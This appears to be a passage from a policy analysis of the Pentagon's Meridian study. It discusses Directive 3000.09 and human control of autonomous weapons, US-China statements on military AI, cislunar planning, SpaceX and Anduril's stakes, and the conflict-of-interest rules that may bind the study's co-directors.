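How much oversight there is to lose depends largely on one document, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It replaced a 2012 version, and part of its purpose is to make failures rarer and less harmful. The directive sorts weapons by who chooses the target, as Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* explains:

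| Category | Who selects the target | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | A person | Picks a target or a specific group of targets, which the weapon then attacks |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon | Watches and can step in |
| Autonomous | The weapon | Nothing further after switching it on |

The directive doesn't ban any of these. It also doesn't contain the phrase "human in the loop", a point the Center for Strategic and International Studies made about the 2012 version in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. It requires that every weapon let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and that senior officials review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Emil Michael, who commissioned Meridian, is one of the three officials who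 must approve development, as under secretary for research and engineering.

The department has never formally defined "appropriate". Just Security notes that American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment varies with the situation. This reasoning is sensible, since a ship's crew may have seconds to stop an incoming missile over open sea, while a drone operator above a city may have several minutes and thousands of civilians below. But it is hard to prove that anyone has broken such a flexible standard.

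Even the line between the categories can be unclear. A commander might send a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks, which counts as a specific group that a person has selected. If the tanks scatter before the drones arrive, the directive does not make clear whether the swarm may pursue them individually. It is also unclear how the categories apply to AI that plans operations and proposes courses of action to commanders but never fires a weapon.

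Human Rights Watch (2023) also faults the directive for letting officials waive the review and for not applying to the CIA, which has used armed drones. The organisation wants a treaty and a national law that prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

For now, Just Security reads the directive as not authorising any offensive, fully autonomous weapon, though the department has never directly denied fielding one. Anduril's Altius drones show how much of this restraint is a choice. They can recognise and track targets and coordinate an attack under one person's command, but Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator still decides whether each drone strikes. The same drones would move down the table if the department changed its instructions to the operator.

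### Rules that are changing during the study

The directive may soon change. In mid-2026 the White House issued a memorandum, NSPM-11, to speed up the use of AI in intelligence and war. According to Small Wars Journal, it gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, requires a review every year after that, and keeps commanders personally accountable. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes that it also rescinds President Biden's October 2024 memorandum on the subject. The deadline had passed by late October, apparently without a published revision, so Meridian's panel is choosing weapons for the next decade without knowing which rules on human control those weapons will have to meet.

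Congress may settle some of this by law. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into statute and define the phrase in more detail. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), operators would need ways to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and the weapon would have to record how it selected targets. The department would also log failures and near misses. The draft forbids using AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not for choosing nuclear targets.

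The senators want controls on these weapons, but they also urge the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. A law would be harder to change than a directive, which the department can rewrite by itself.

Enforcement of the draft could still be weak. The draft relies on the Pentagon's operational test office to check that weapons work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, but the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The proposed cut supports Murphy's complaint better than anything Hegseth said at Quantico.

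### What the United States and China said in November

Trump and Xi discussed military AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, seven weeks after Hegseth set Meridian's task. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should "always be involved" in military decisions that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" and that no major operation should start without a human involved.

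These promises differ in which decisions require a person. If a person must take part in any military decision, a drone may not choose even a single truck to destroy on its own. If a person only has to take part in launching a major operation, a general could order an offensive and let machines choose every target in it.

China gave a broader and vaguer account, saying the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) noted that no written statement after the talks included the agreement on military decisions. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) Neither government has explained how the understanding would work, as *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military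 AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes.

The understanding still gives diplomats something to build on. But an autonomous drone could satisfy Bessent's narrower version with no change to its design, so the panel has little reason to treat the understanding as a limit.

### How a study could change a lunar base

Altaf acknowledges that Meridian has not ordered a weapon for cislunar space, created a lunar unit or announced a deployment date. Its public documents name neither a threat near the Moon nor a weapon to counter one. He argues that the study could still change what people build there, because the department has now put the region on its list of possible battlefields.

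Altaf begins with three statements made in September. On 14 September, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink said the United States had weapons in orbit, without identifying them. Two days later General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the armed forces must be ready to "fight, endure, and win" anywhere from the ocean floor to the region around the Moon. Hegseth announced Meridian at the end of the month. Altaf does not give the three equal weight, since Meink was talking about Earth orbit, Caine announced no lunar campaign and Meridian is only a study. But he sees them together as a sign that military planning is moving farther from Earth.

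To survive, the crew of a lunar base will need relay satellites, navigation signals and supply flights, all of which operate in or pass through the space around the Moon. An attacker could therefore harm the base without landing anything near it, by jamming a relay or hacking a data link. Without a link to Earth, the crew would lose access to medical advice and some warnings. Losing control of the reactor could be worse, because it would probably power the heating and oxygen production.

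Engineers who take that danger seriously will want extra batteries, shielding, local sensors, manual controls and a reactor that the crew can shut down without permission from Earth, all of which protect astronauts. Altaf argues that once Chinese planners know the Pentagon is studying war in the region, they have reason to ask what this equipment could do, whatever Washington says it is for. A sensor that warns an American crew of an approaching spacecraft can also track Chinese spacecraft, so measures to protect a base could look like preparations to control who comes near it.

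This is a near-term concern. NASA hopes to land astronauts as soon as early 2028 and to have a reactor on the surface by 2030, and it is seeking technology for a base at the south pole. China plans a basic station at the same pole by 2035. Engineers will decide on much of the wiring well before either country has a permanent crew there. Altaf concludes that Washington needs safety rules before it needs a policy on lunar weapons.

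There is good evidence that governments read each other's civil projects this way. China and Russia plan a nuclear power plant on the Moon, and a brief by the Washington think tank FDD (2026) quotes a warning in a NASA directive that the first country with a reactor there could "declare a keep-out zone". Chinese officials can presumably see an American reactor as a possible way to keep others out too.

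It is harder to show that Meridian adds much to the suspicion. Xinhua's *No new "Star Wars" in space* (2026) described a "worrying expansion of military ambitions beyond Earth" on 17 September, before the study existed. Xinhua is a state news agency, so this is partly a public-relations line, but it shows that Beijing already had enough to complain about. The space blog Fliegerfaust also reports that a December 2025 executive order required the Pentagon to detect and counter threats "through cislunar space". NASA would want spare batteries and manual controls anyway, since relays also break down without an attack.

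The sensors might even reduce tensions. According to another article in The Space Review, a network of many small sensors would deter an attack near the Moon by making suspicious movements hard to hide and revealing intentions over time. This works best if both sides can trust what the sensors are for, which supports Altaf's call for rules.

Existing law sets only some limits on weapons near the Moon. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids military bases, weapons tests and manoeuvres on the Moon and nuclear weapons in orbit, but it does not ban conventional weapons between Earth orbit and the Moon. The space lawyer Michelle Hanlon told a Harvard audience in October that the treaty is too vague to settle disputes over lunar territory, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Space Law Expert Calls 1967 Treaty Too Vague for Modern Moon Race* (2026). Meridian could lawfully recommend a satellite that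 jams lunar relays, the kind of weapon Altaf's argument is about.

### Biotechnology

No critic seems to have commented on the biotechnology part of Meridian's remit. The treaty limit is much firmer than in space, because the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it allows vaccines, detectors and protective equipment. The Army already has a defensive strategy to be able to fight in a "bio-contested environment" by 2035, according to *AI-powered biowarfare is coming; the Army lays plans to ‘fight through’ it* (Tucker, 2026). The panel could add to that work without legal difficulty.

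### Whether rivals' weapons answer the objection

Defenders of the study can reply that rivals are building these systems anyway, which is largely true of autonomous weapons. According to Just Security, in February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a drone that can reportedly find, select and attack a target without an operator. If the Pentagon refused to study such weapons, it would also be slow to learn how to defeat them.

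The evidence is weaker for the region near the Moon. Researchers at Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an have studied how conflict could spread there and identified a vulnerable region of cislunar space, according to The News International's *China warns moon could become Earth’s next battleground* (2026). Like Meridian, their work is a study, and it does not prove that a weapon exists. But anyone alarmed by it has in effect accepted Altaf's claim that studies send signals.

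Competition with China is also no reason to leave limits out of the study. Bessent, who wants American laboratories to stay ahead of China's, said the agreement on human involvement had "nothing to do with competition". If a member of Trump's cabinet thinks the country can compete with China and still keep people in charge, the panel can consider both aims.

A second reply is that the study can assess capability without settling policy, because the department already has a directive and a review process for autonomous weapons. On this view, the panel identifies what is possible and officials decide later what is acceptable. Engineers often work this way, and it saves time when most ideas will never be built.

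It works less well when the design determines the policy. If the panel recommended swarms of 50 drones under one operator, and each drone found one target a minute in battle, an operator who had to approve every strike would have just over a second for each. Anyone using the swarm as intended would have to give up approving individual strikes, even though the panel had never mentioned human control. Reviewers could still object, but by then the department might have spent years and a lot of money on the design.

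Hegseth could answer much of this objection without making the panel write policy. He could ask it to state, for each weapon it recommends, who would select the targets, how an operator could stop an attack and how China or Russia would probably respond. The panel needs rough answers to all these questions anyway to judge whether the weapon would work.

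## What the co-directors' companies stand to gain

In their complaint, CREW, Public Citizen and POGO say that Musk and Luckey have "substantial financial interests" in what Meridian recommends. This is easier to check for Musk, because SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026 and now has to publish its accounts. Luckey's company, Anduril, is private and discloses much less.

News reports often quote a contract's ceiling, the most the government may spend under it, but the government can end up spending far less. Money counts as obligated only once an agency has legally committed it. *SpaceX Government Contracts & Risk Analysis 2026*, from the investors' website Space Odyssey Hub, estimates SpaceX's lifetime federal commitments at about $22 billion, while the government obligated $3.8 billion in the 2024 fiscal year.

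### SpaceX's government business

SpaceX had revenue of about $18.7 billion in 2025, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026). *One Number From SpaceX's Pre-IPO Disclosures Reveals Just How Fragile This Business* (Phillips, 2026) puts the US government's share of that revenue at 20.9% (about $3.9 billion), down from 25.2% in 2023.

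Only part of this money comes from the Pentagon, since NASA and the intelligence agencies are also large customers. According to SamSearch's *SpaceX Dominates Federal Satellite Contracting with Increased Sales*, the Pentagon supplied nearly 43% of SpaceX's federal contract money from fiscal 2023 to 2025. At that rate, defence work brought in roughly $1.7 billion in 2025. The true figure is probably higher, because public award data leave out much classified work.

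Launch is the most established part of the business. In 2025 SpaceX flew 11 of the 12 medium and heavy missions in the main national-security launch programme. *SpaceX, ULA, Blue Origin win $13 billion in Pentagon launch contracts* (Johnson, 2025) reported that the Space Force split contracts worth about $13 billion among the three companies that April. Space Odyssey Hub puts SpaceX's share at up to $5.9 billion. The Space Force pays through individual orders. One April 2026 order, for a single launch, is worth $142.2 million, all of it obligated, according to award data on HigherGov. In January, Space Systems Command, which buys launches for the Space Force, announced another $739 million in orders for SpaceX to launch military and spy satellites.

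SpaceX's military satellite business is growing faster. The company adapted its Starshield satellites from Starlink, its internet network, to track targets, take reconnaissance images and warn of missile launches. In May 2026 the Space Force awarded SpaceX $2.29 billion for a military data network and $4.16 billion for satellites that track aircraft, according to Basenor's *SpaceX Wins $6.4B in Space Force Contracts in One Week*. Basenor is a retailer's blog, but the broker XTB also counts more than $6 billion in multi-year Starshield contracts. The two awards exceed SpaceX's total government revenue for 2025, though they will be paid over several years.

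Missile defence could eventually be worth much more. In April 2026 the Space Force chose 12 companies, including SpaceX and Anduril, to develop interceptors for Golden Dome that would destroy missiles from orbit. The companies share up to $3.2 billion and must demonstrate the technology by 2028, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX, Anduril Among Companies to Win Golden Dome Contracts* (2026). The Congressional Budget Office estimates that a full network could cost as much as $542 billion over 20 years, Fortune (2026) reported. That is about $27 billion a year, seven times SpaceX's government revenue in 2025. SpaceX could also profit from launching the interceptors if another company's design wins.

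The Pentagon's use of Grok matters much less to SpaceX's income. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Grok's maker, xAI, a contract worth up to $200 million, and SpaceX absorbed xAI in February 2026. Collins (2026) noted in *Pete Hegseth Introduces War Department Strategy to Accelerate AI Adoption* that GenAI.mil, which carries Grok, is one of seven priority projects in Hegseth's AI strategy. According to *SpaceX's May 2026 Defense Surge* (2026), a machine-written summary, SpaceX and seven other firms have approval to run AI on classified networks. But Gerut (2026) reported in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* that SpaceX's AI business had revenue of $7.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that pace it takes in $200 million in under three days, largely by renting out computing power.

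That growth has made government work a smaller part of the company. *SpaceX Q3 2026* (Boucher, 2026) reported total revenue of $14.6 billion for the quarter. If government revenue had stayed at its 2025 average of about $1 billion a quarter, its share would have fallen to about 7%. Government revenue has probably risen, since SpaceX won large awards in May and reported $1.8 billion in second-quarter connectivity revenue from businesses and governments, about twice the figure a year earlier. The company does not report how much of that sum came from governments.

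SpaceX still has reasons to care about its standing with officials. Its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, warns investors that agencies can cancel or shrink its contracts, and that failing to maintain good relationships with them could hurt its business. In June 2025, during Musk's feud with Trump, the White House told NASA and the Pentagon to list their SpaceX contracts for a possible review, according to Space Odyssey Hub. The government cancelled none of them.

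### Anduril's Army contract

Anduril's biggest award is an Army contract with a ceiling of $20 billion. The U.S. Army (2026) announced it on 13 March, six months before Meridian. The agreement replaces about 120 separate Anduril contracts and centres on the company's Lattice software, according to Nextgov's *Army, Anduril enter into new $20B enterprise agreement* (2026). Lattice combines data from many sensors and lets operators direct drones and other weapons from one screen.

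The Army can spend up to $20 billion under its contract with Anduril but has not promised to. It has agreed prices in advance and can place orders until March 2036, according to Particle.news' *U.S. Army Awards 10-Year Enterprise Contract to Anduril*. The first order, for defences against drones, was worth $87 million, according to The Machine Herald's *U.S. Army Awards Anduril a $20 Billion Enterprise Contract* (2026), an AI-written article. That is less than 0.5% of the ceiling. If the Army spent the full amount, Anduril would receive an average of $2 billion a year, about twice its 2024 revenue.

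The contract also makes Anduril's products easier to buy. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that Matt Steckman, the company's president, called it "an ordering guide" that any federal buyer can use. If Meridian recommended something Anduril already sells under this agreement, the Army could order it without negotiating a new contract, while a start-up with a similar product might have to wait months for one.

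The Army signed an agreement similar to Anduril's with Palantir in August 2025, with a ceiling of $10 billion, according to DroneXL (2026). Mathews (2026) sees March 2026 as a possible turning point at which the Pentagon moved from small trials with defence start-ups to large bets on a few of them. Anduril was therefore already doing well under Hegseth when he asked Luckey to co-direct the study.

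### Where the study's fields overlap with their products

The table covers the five fields in Hegseth's memo, plus space, which the department added in its announcement. It includes Tesla because the company works on robots and self-driving cars, though Tesla has no defence business comparable to those of the other two companies. Dollar figures marked "up to" are maximum amounts.

| Field | SpaceX | Tesla | Anduril | Main awards already held |
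|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | Grok models, rented computing power | Self-driving software | Lattice | Grok on GenAI.mil (up to $200 million); Anduril's Army contract (up to $20 billion) |
| Autonomy | Rockets that land themselves; no combat drones | Self-driving cars | Robot wingmen, Altius and Ghost X drones, Anvil interceptors, Barracuda cruise missiles | Anduril's Army contract; an Air Force order for prototype wingmen |
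| Robotics | No separate product | Optimus humanoid robot, in development | Uncrewed submarines | None known for Optimus |
| Directed energy | No known product | No product | No known weapon of its own | None |
| Biotechnology | No product; early plans for "human augmentation" | No product | No product | None |
| Space | Launch, Starlink, Starshield, a Moon lander | No product | Space-based interceptor, in development | SpaceX: launch (up to $5.9 billion), satellites ($6.4 billion), lander ($4 billion, from NASA); both: a share of up to $3.2 billion for interceptors |

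The study overlaps most with Anduril's business in autonomy and with SpaceX's in space. McQue and Bowman's concern about autonomous weapons therefore applies much more directly to Anduril. SpaceX would benefit mainly from selling the satellite links and AI models that a large drone force might need.

Neither SpaceX nor Anduril has a known product in directed energy or biotechnology, so the co-directors have little to gain from pushing these fields. Anduril sells jammers, but these disrupt signals without damaging the target. Its Lattice software could, however, aim a laser that another company built. SpaceX describes its human augmentation work as early-stage and commercially unproven, but Musk also controls Neuralink, which makes brain implants. Other panel members may have interests in these fields. Panel member Bob Smith, for example, sits on the board of Parsons, which has built a laser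 that clears unexploded bombs from runways.

SpaceX's potential gain from military work in cislunar space is harder to judge. The company holds NASA contracts worth about $4 billion for a lander to carry astronauts to the Moon, so it would be an obvious supplier for any military project there. But SpaceX told investors in June that it had not yet attempted to refuel its Starship rocket in orbit, which its lunar plans depend on. A recommendation to operate near the Moon would help SpaceX most if refueling works, and even then the company might earn little from it for years.

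### What the three men own

Musk owned about 42% of SpaceX's equity in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX’s public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026). Most of his shares carry ten votes each, so SpaceX expected in its June prospectus that he would hold about 82.4% of the votes after the share sale, enough to choose the whole board. He can therefore decide whether the company bids for work that the study recommends.

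Musk would gain far more from a small rise in SpaceX's share price than from a typical government contract. If SpaceX made a 10% profit on an extra $1 billion of government work, his share of that profit would be about $40 million. His stake was worth more than $700 billion at the $1.75 trillion valuation that the company was seeking in April. If investors expected Meridian to lead to large space programmes and SpaceX's value rose by 1%, he would gain about $7 billion, even if the government bought nothing.

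SpaceX has also promised Musk more than a billion extra shares if its market value passes certain thresholds, but Meridian is very unlikely to earn him these, because most of them also require a permanent colony of a million people on Mars and the rest require enormous data centres in space.

Luckey's interest is harder to measure because Anduril does not have to publish its list of shareholders. Investors valued the company at $30.5 billion in June 2025, when each percentage point he held was worth about $305 million. Musk has far more money at stake, but a change in what the Pentagon buys would affect a much larger part of Luckey's company than of Musk's, because Anduril has no rental business like SpaceX's.

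Gingrich has no known stake in a weapons maker, and the watchdog groups do not accuse him of having one. He runs Gingrich 360, a consulting and media company that does not have to name its clients because it is private. He could have an indirect interest if any of them sell to the Pentagon, but there is no public evidence that they do.

### An illustration: 1,000 robot wingmen

Suppose Meridian recommends that the Air Force buy 1,000 low-cost autonomous aircraft over five years at $20 million each, for a total of $20 billion. These invented numbers help show how much Anduril might gain and what that gain would depend on.

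Several companies could bid. The Air Force chose Anduril and General Atomics in 2024 to build prototypes of the first aircraft of this kind, so both would start with an advantage. Boeing, Northrop Grumman, Lockheed Martin and Kratos have also built or designed uncrewed military aircraft. If the Air Force split the order equally between Anduril and one other company, Anduril would receive $10 billion, or $2 billion a year. Anduril would receive $5 billion if it were one of four equal winners, and nothing if it lost.

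Even the $10 billion overstates the effect of the study, because the Air Force already wants aircraft like these. If it would have bought 600 anyway, the recommendation adds only 400. Selling half of those would bring Anduril $4 billion in revenue. At a 10% profit margin, the company would make $400 million, and Luckey's share would be $4 million for each percentage point of the company he owned.

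Which companies benefit also depends on how the panel words its advice. A call for "1,000 low-cost aircraft" would let a fairly wide range of companies compete, while a call for aircraft that work with the Army's existing control software would favour Anduril, which makes the Lattice software. Anduril can also profit when a rival wins a missile contract, because it makes rocket motors and the rival's missile may need one.

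### Whether they would have won the work anyway

SpaceX and Anduril won all these contracts before Meridian began, so they do not need the study to sell to the Pentagon. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *SpaceX Sweeps Another Round of Space Force's More Commercial-Like Launch Orders* reported that SpaceX had won every order so far in the part of the launch programme where companies compete for each batch of missions. HigherGov lists only one bid for one of these orders, from December 2025 and worth up to $163 million. A favourable study could hardly have improved SpaceX's chances.

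SpaceX may not want much more launch work. The company warned in its prospectus that it might put its own payloads ahead of additional government contracts, because it needs its rockets to build data centres in orbit. It was more enthusiastic about secure communications and intelligence for governments, which it said tend to bring "higher value and longer-duration contracts". If Musk's business interests affected his advice, they would be more likely to affect what he said about satellites than about rockets.

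The study could matter more in markets that no company leads yet, such as space-based interceptors. Nobody has shown that these interceptors work, and the government has not decided whether to buy any. If the study recommends going ahead, all 12 companies with prototype contracts, including SpaceX and Anduril, would benefit. They would lose out if it recommends relying on ground-based defences instead.

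A company can also gain from what a study leaves out. The single bid in December suggests that the Space Force needs more launch competition, and a panel without Musk might recommend paying to develop another supplier. If Meridian doesn't mention that option, SpaceX keeps its lead, and outsiders cannot tell whether Musk discouraged it or nobody raised it.

It will be hard to find bias by comparing the January report with what SpaceX and Anduril sell. A report that favours drones and satellites would prove little either way, because Hegseth chose the fields before the panel met, and long before the study Luckey had publicly supported autonomous weapons and Musk had publicly preferred drones to crewed fighters. If the report recommends large programmes for lasers or biotechnology, that would be hard to explain by the companies' products.

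## Which conflict-of-interest rules apply to the co-directors

The January report alone is unlikely to reveal bias, so the rules that apply before then matter a lot. They are much stricter if Musk and Luckey are temporary federal officials than if they are outside consultants to MITRE, and the department has not said which they are. If they are officials, they could commit a crime by advising on a subject in which they have a conflict of interest. If they are consultants, they are limited mainly by the terms they agreed with MITRE.

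### What the department and MITRE have said

According to The Dispute Index's summary, the department told NPR in a written statement that MITRE runs the safeguards, but did not describe them. No co-director's disclosure form, waiver or recusal agreement (a promise to stay out of certain decisions) appears to be public, nor does any MITRE conflict policy written for the study.

MITRE says the National Security Engineering Center, the FFRDC it runs for the department, works with "no commercial conflicts of interest". That fairly describes MITRE itself, but such an organisation can still take advice from people with commercial interests.

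The Pentagon's silence about the co-directors' status is weak evidence that Musk and Luckey have an unusual arrangement, because the department seems to keep quiet about outside advisers in general. In August, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that three conservative commentators held Pentagon assignments as "special government employees" or "highly qualified experts". A spokesperson would not say what they did, how long they would stay or whether the government paid them.

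### If they are special government employees

Congress created the category of special government employee in 1962 so that agencies could bring in outsiders for temporary work. Most of these employees are experts, consultants or members of advisory committees (Michigan Public, 2025), and they may work with or without pay for up to 130 days in any 365. Meridian's co-directors could work on all 120 days of the study and stay under that limit. The Defense Department also normally uses this category to appoint outsiders to its advisory boards, including the Defense Policy Board, on which Gingrich sat.

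The main rule for these employees is section 208 of the federal criminal code. It bars officials from taking part personally and substantially in a "particular matter" that they know will affect their own finances or those of a spouse, a minor child or an organisation they help to run. The maximum sentence is a year in prison, or five years if the violation is wilful.

Section 208 expressly covers recommendations and advice, so the department's point that the panel makes no decisions would not protect a co-director. The law has no exception for sincere advice, so Luckey could break it by recommending Anduril's drone even if he believed it was the best available.

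Conflict-of-interest law can require ordinary officials to recuse themselves from an entire programme. POGO reported that the wife of Thomas Williams, a White House budget official who oversees defence programmes, held between $2 million and $10 million of Palantir stock. To avoid breaking the law, POGO wrote, he "would have to recuse entirely" from Golden Dome. Musk's stake in SpaceX is tens of thousands of times larger, and SpaceX is already developing an interceptor for Golden Dome.

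The hardest question for Meridian is what counts as a particular matter. Under the government's ethics regulations, a particular matter must focus on specific people or companies, or on a small, identifiable class of them, so broad policy that affects a large and varied group does not count. For example, under the regulations, deciding how the United States should respond to the invasion of an ally is not a particular matter, but deciding whether to close one oil pumping station in the war zone is.

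Meridian's work could fall on either side of that line:

- A forecast that AI will change war affects most of the economy, so Musk could almost certainly contribute to it.
- A recommendation to buy robot wingmen affects perhaps half a dozen manufacturers, which is probably a small enough class to count.
- A recommendation to fund space-based interceptors affects mainly the 12 companies with prototype contracts, including SpaceX and Anduril, and is even more likely to count.

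Hegseth asked for "actionable solutions". More specific advice from the co-directors would be more useful to him but would also increase their legal risk.

The financial effect must also be "direct and predictable", and the co-directors' lawyers could reasonably argue that a recommendation in January would not meet that test. It earns SpaceX nothing unless officials adopt it, Congress pays for it and SpaceX wins the contract. This argument is strongest for weapons nobody has designed yet and weaker for products the Army can already order from Anduril at agreed prices.

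### Waivers

The department can waive section 208 for an official in writing. For an ordinary waiver, the appointing official must find that the financial interest is "not so substantial" that it is likely to affect the person's work. That finding would be very hard to make honestly about Musk's 42% of SpaceX or a founder's shares in Anduril.

A looser waiver exists for members of committees covered by FACA, the advisory-committee law. It lets the official certify that the government's need for the person outweighs the potential conflict. Hegseth came close to making that argument when he praised the co-directors. But he could use this waiver only if Meridian is such a committee. Watchdogs argue that it is, while the department seems to have described MITRE's role in a way meant to avoid that classification. If the department conceded the point, it could clear Musk and Luckey more easily,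 but it would have to publish a charter and open Meridian's meetings to the public.

The agency must generally give a copy of either kind of waiver to anyone who asks, but special government employees' financial disclosure forms are usually confidential. Public Citizen has complained that the administration uses special government employee status to shield people in powerful roles from disclosure requirements.

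The Justice Department enforces section 208, and private groups cannot sue under it. CREW, Public Citizen and POGO brought their case under the advisory-committee law and the law on agency procedure, so a win would not establish that anyone had an illegal conflict. The Trump administration seems very unlikely to prosecute Musk, but prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges, so the next administration could still charge a co-director.

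### If they are representatives or consultants

Some advisory committee members serve as representatives. They speak for a group with a stake in the subject, such as an industry or a trade union, and are expected to favor its interests. The government does not treat them as employees, so section 208 does not apply to them.

The co-directors do not fit the description of representatives well. A representative of the drone industry would argue for drone makers in general, while Hegseth presented Musk, Luckey and Gingrich as exceptional individuals. Under government ethics guidance, people whom an agency picks for their personal expertise should normally be special government employees. An agency that called such people representatives just to avoid section 208 would be misusing the label.

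The department's account of MITRE's role suggests the co-directors are more likely to be consultants or unpaid advisers to MITRE. Section 208 generally does not apply to a contractor's staff. A weaker rule covers some of them, including self-employed subcontractors, if they help the government plan purchases or decide what to buy. Under that rule, MITRE would have to collect a statement of their financial interests, keep them off work that could benefit them, stop them from using inside information for private gain, and report violations to the department.

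Whether this rule covers the co-directors depends on how closely their work resembles planning a purchase, and it might not apply to an unpaid adviser without a subcontract. MITRE could still make the co-directors agree to the same conditions. But if Musk broke them, MITRE's main remedy would be to remove him from a study that Hegseth publicly asked him to lead.

| Possible status | Main limit on conflicts | Who enforces it | What the public can obtain |
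|---|---|---|---|
| Special government employee | Section 208, a criminal law | Department ethics officials, then the Justice Department | Waivers, on request |
| Representative on an advisory committee | Few personal limits | The department | Committee records, including the member's role |
| Paid consultant to MITRE | Contract terms and, for some work, the rule on contractors' staff | MITRE, then the department | Usually nothing |
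| Unpaid adviser to MITRE | Whatever the adviser agreed to | MITRE | Usually nothing |

Lawyers decide whether someone is a federal employee by looking at who appointed the person, whether the work is the government's own and whether a federal official supervises it, so the department's choice of label alone does not settle the matter. The watchdogs wrote in their complaint that Meridian "was created and is directed by DoD leadership". They wrote this to support their advisory-committee claim, but if it is true, it also suggests that the co-directors are federal employees. Evidence that MITRE recruited them, sets their tasks and can dismiss them would suggest that they are not.

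The choice matters less for Gingrich. As a special government employee, he would have to treat his consulting firm's interests as his own. Section 208 would not automatically cover the firm's clients, but a separate impartiality rule could keep him out of matters involving a recent client.

### When a co-director's company bids

Other rules apply to companies and could keep one out of a competition years after the study. They deal with organisational conflicts of interest, which come in three kinds:

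- *Impaired objectivity*: a contractor's other interests could bias the advice it gives the government.
- *Unequal access to information*: a company learned something useful through government work that its rivals cannot see.
- *Biased ground rules*: a company helped to set the terms of a competition that it then enters.

The wording of these rules is changing. In April 2025 Trump ordered officials to cut the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rulebook, to only the provisions required by statute or needed for sound purchasing. Agencies began using the shorter text before the formal rule-making was complete. The three tests do not depend on the old text, because a December 2022 law requires the regulations to define them and decades of rulings on disputed contracts apply them. Older contracts generally keep the clauses the parties signed, so MITRE's exact duties depend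 on its contract.

A hypothetical case shows how the tests would work. Suppose Luckey learns from a classified briefing in November that an American base can stop 30 attacking drones at once but not 60. In January the study recommends a cheap interceptor that a base could launch in large numbers. The Army asks for bids in 2028, and Anduril, which already makes interceptors, submits one.

The impaired-objectivity test matters while the study is under way. The contracting officer, who manages MITRE's contract, could protect the advice by telling MITRE to keep Luckey out of the discussion of interceptors. Once the report is finished, the test gives the Army little reason to reject a bid from Anduril, because Anduril was not the company giving the advice.

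Unequal access matters when the Army prepares the competition in 2028. The Army could reduce Anduril's advantage by telling every cleared bidder that the system must stop 60 drones, but Anduril may already have had two years to design for that number. Luckey could also sign an agreement in November not to share what he learned and to stay out of the bid. That agreement would be more convincing if he had retired, but he still helps decide what Anduril builds.

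The test on biased ground rules is the most likely to bar Anduril, because no later disclosure can undo a requirement written around its product. The long-standing regulation covers a company that writes a work statement for a competition or supplies material that leads "directly, predictably, and without delay" to such a statement. Anduril would risk being barred if the Army copied the study's description of the interceptor into its request for bids, but the link would probably be too weak if Army engineers spent a year testing alternatives and wrote their own requirement. The old text also made an exception where more than one contractor had helped to prepare the work statement, which could help members of a panel with many companies on it.

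The Army's contracting officer would have to look for such conflicts before awarding the contract. The officer could ask Anduril for a plan to limit the problem, or refuse the award if no plan would work. A senior official could waive the rule in writing. If Anduril won, a losing bidder could protest to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, usually within 10 days of learning the grounds, and the office would rule within 100 days. The office expects hard facts rather than suspicion. The missing records of Meridian's meetings would hurt a rival most at this stage, because a start-up would struggle to prove what Luckey heard in closed meetings two years earlier.

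SpaceX could face another obstacle. Before the rewrite, the regulations barred most contracts with companies that a government employee owned or controlled. Special government employees were usually exempt, but not if the contract arose directly from their government work. Musk has voting control of SpaceX, so the bar could have applied to a contract that arose directly from Meridian, unless a senior official found a compelling reason to allow it. This rule seems to rest on policy rather than statute, so it is more vulnerable to the rewrite than the three tests are.

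### What MITRE's independence adds

As an FFRDC operator, MITRE has broader duties of independence than an ordinary contractor, and it has a strong reason to honour them because its work depends on trust. But those duties fall on MITRE rather than the co-directors, and the agency that sponsors the centre enforces them, mainly through its contract and a review before it renews the arrangement, which can run for up to five years. The department would therefore be judging the independence of a study that its secretary ordered. A rival company could not easily go to court merely because MITRE had deferred too much to Musk.

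A 2006 case shows that the system can catch a conflict of interest, but may do so late. Dennis Blair, a retired admiral, was president of the Institute for Defense Analyses, another non-profit that runs FFRDCs. The institute studied whether the Air Force should buy F-22 fighters under a multi-year contract while Blair sat on the board of EDO, a supplier to the F-22 programme. POGO publicised the connection, and Blair resigned. The Pentagon's inspector general later found that he had broken the institute's rules by not recusing himself, but had not influenced the study.

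The inspector general could reach that conclusion because the institute had written rules and investigators could reconstruct who worked on the study. Meridian's directors have a far more visible role than Blair had in the F-22 work, so an inquiry into Meridian would need better records.

### How Musk's recusal worked in 2025

Musk has been a special government employee before, at DOGE. He was unpaid and left in May 2025, according to ProPublica's *Elon Musk's Demolition Crew*. Section 208 therefore applied to him while his companies held billions of dollars in federal contracts.

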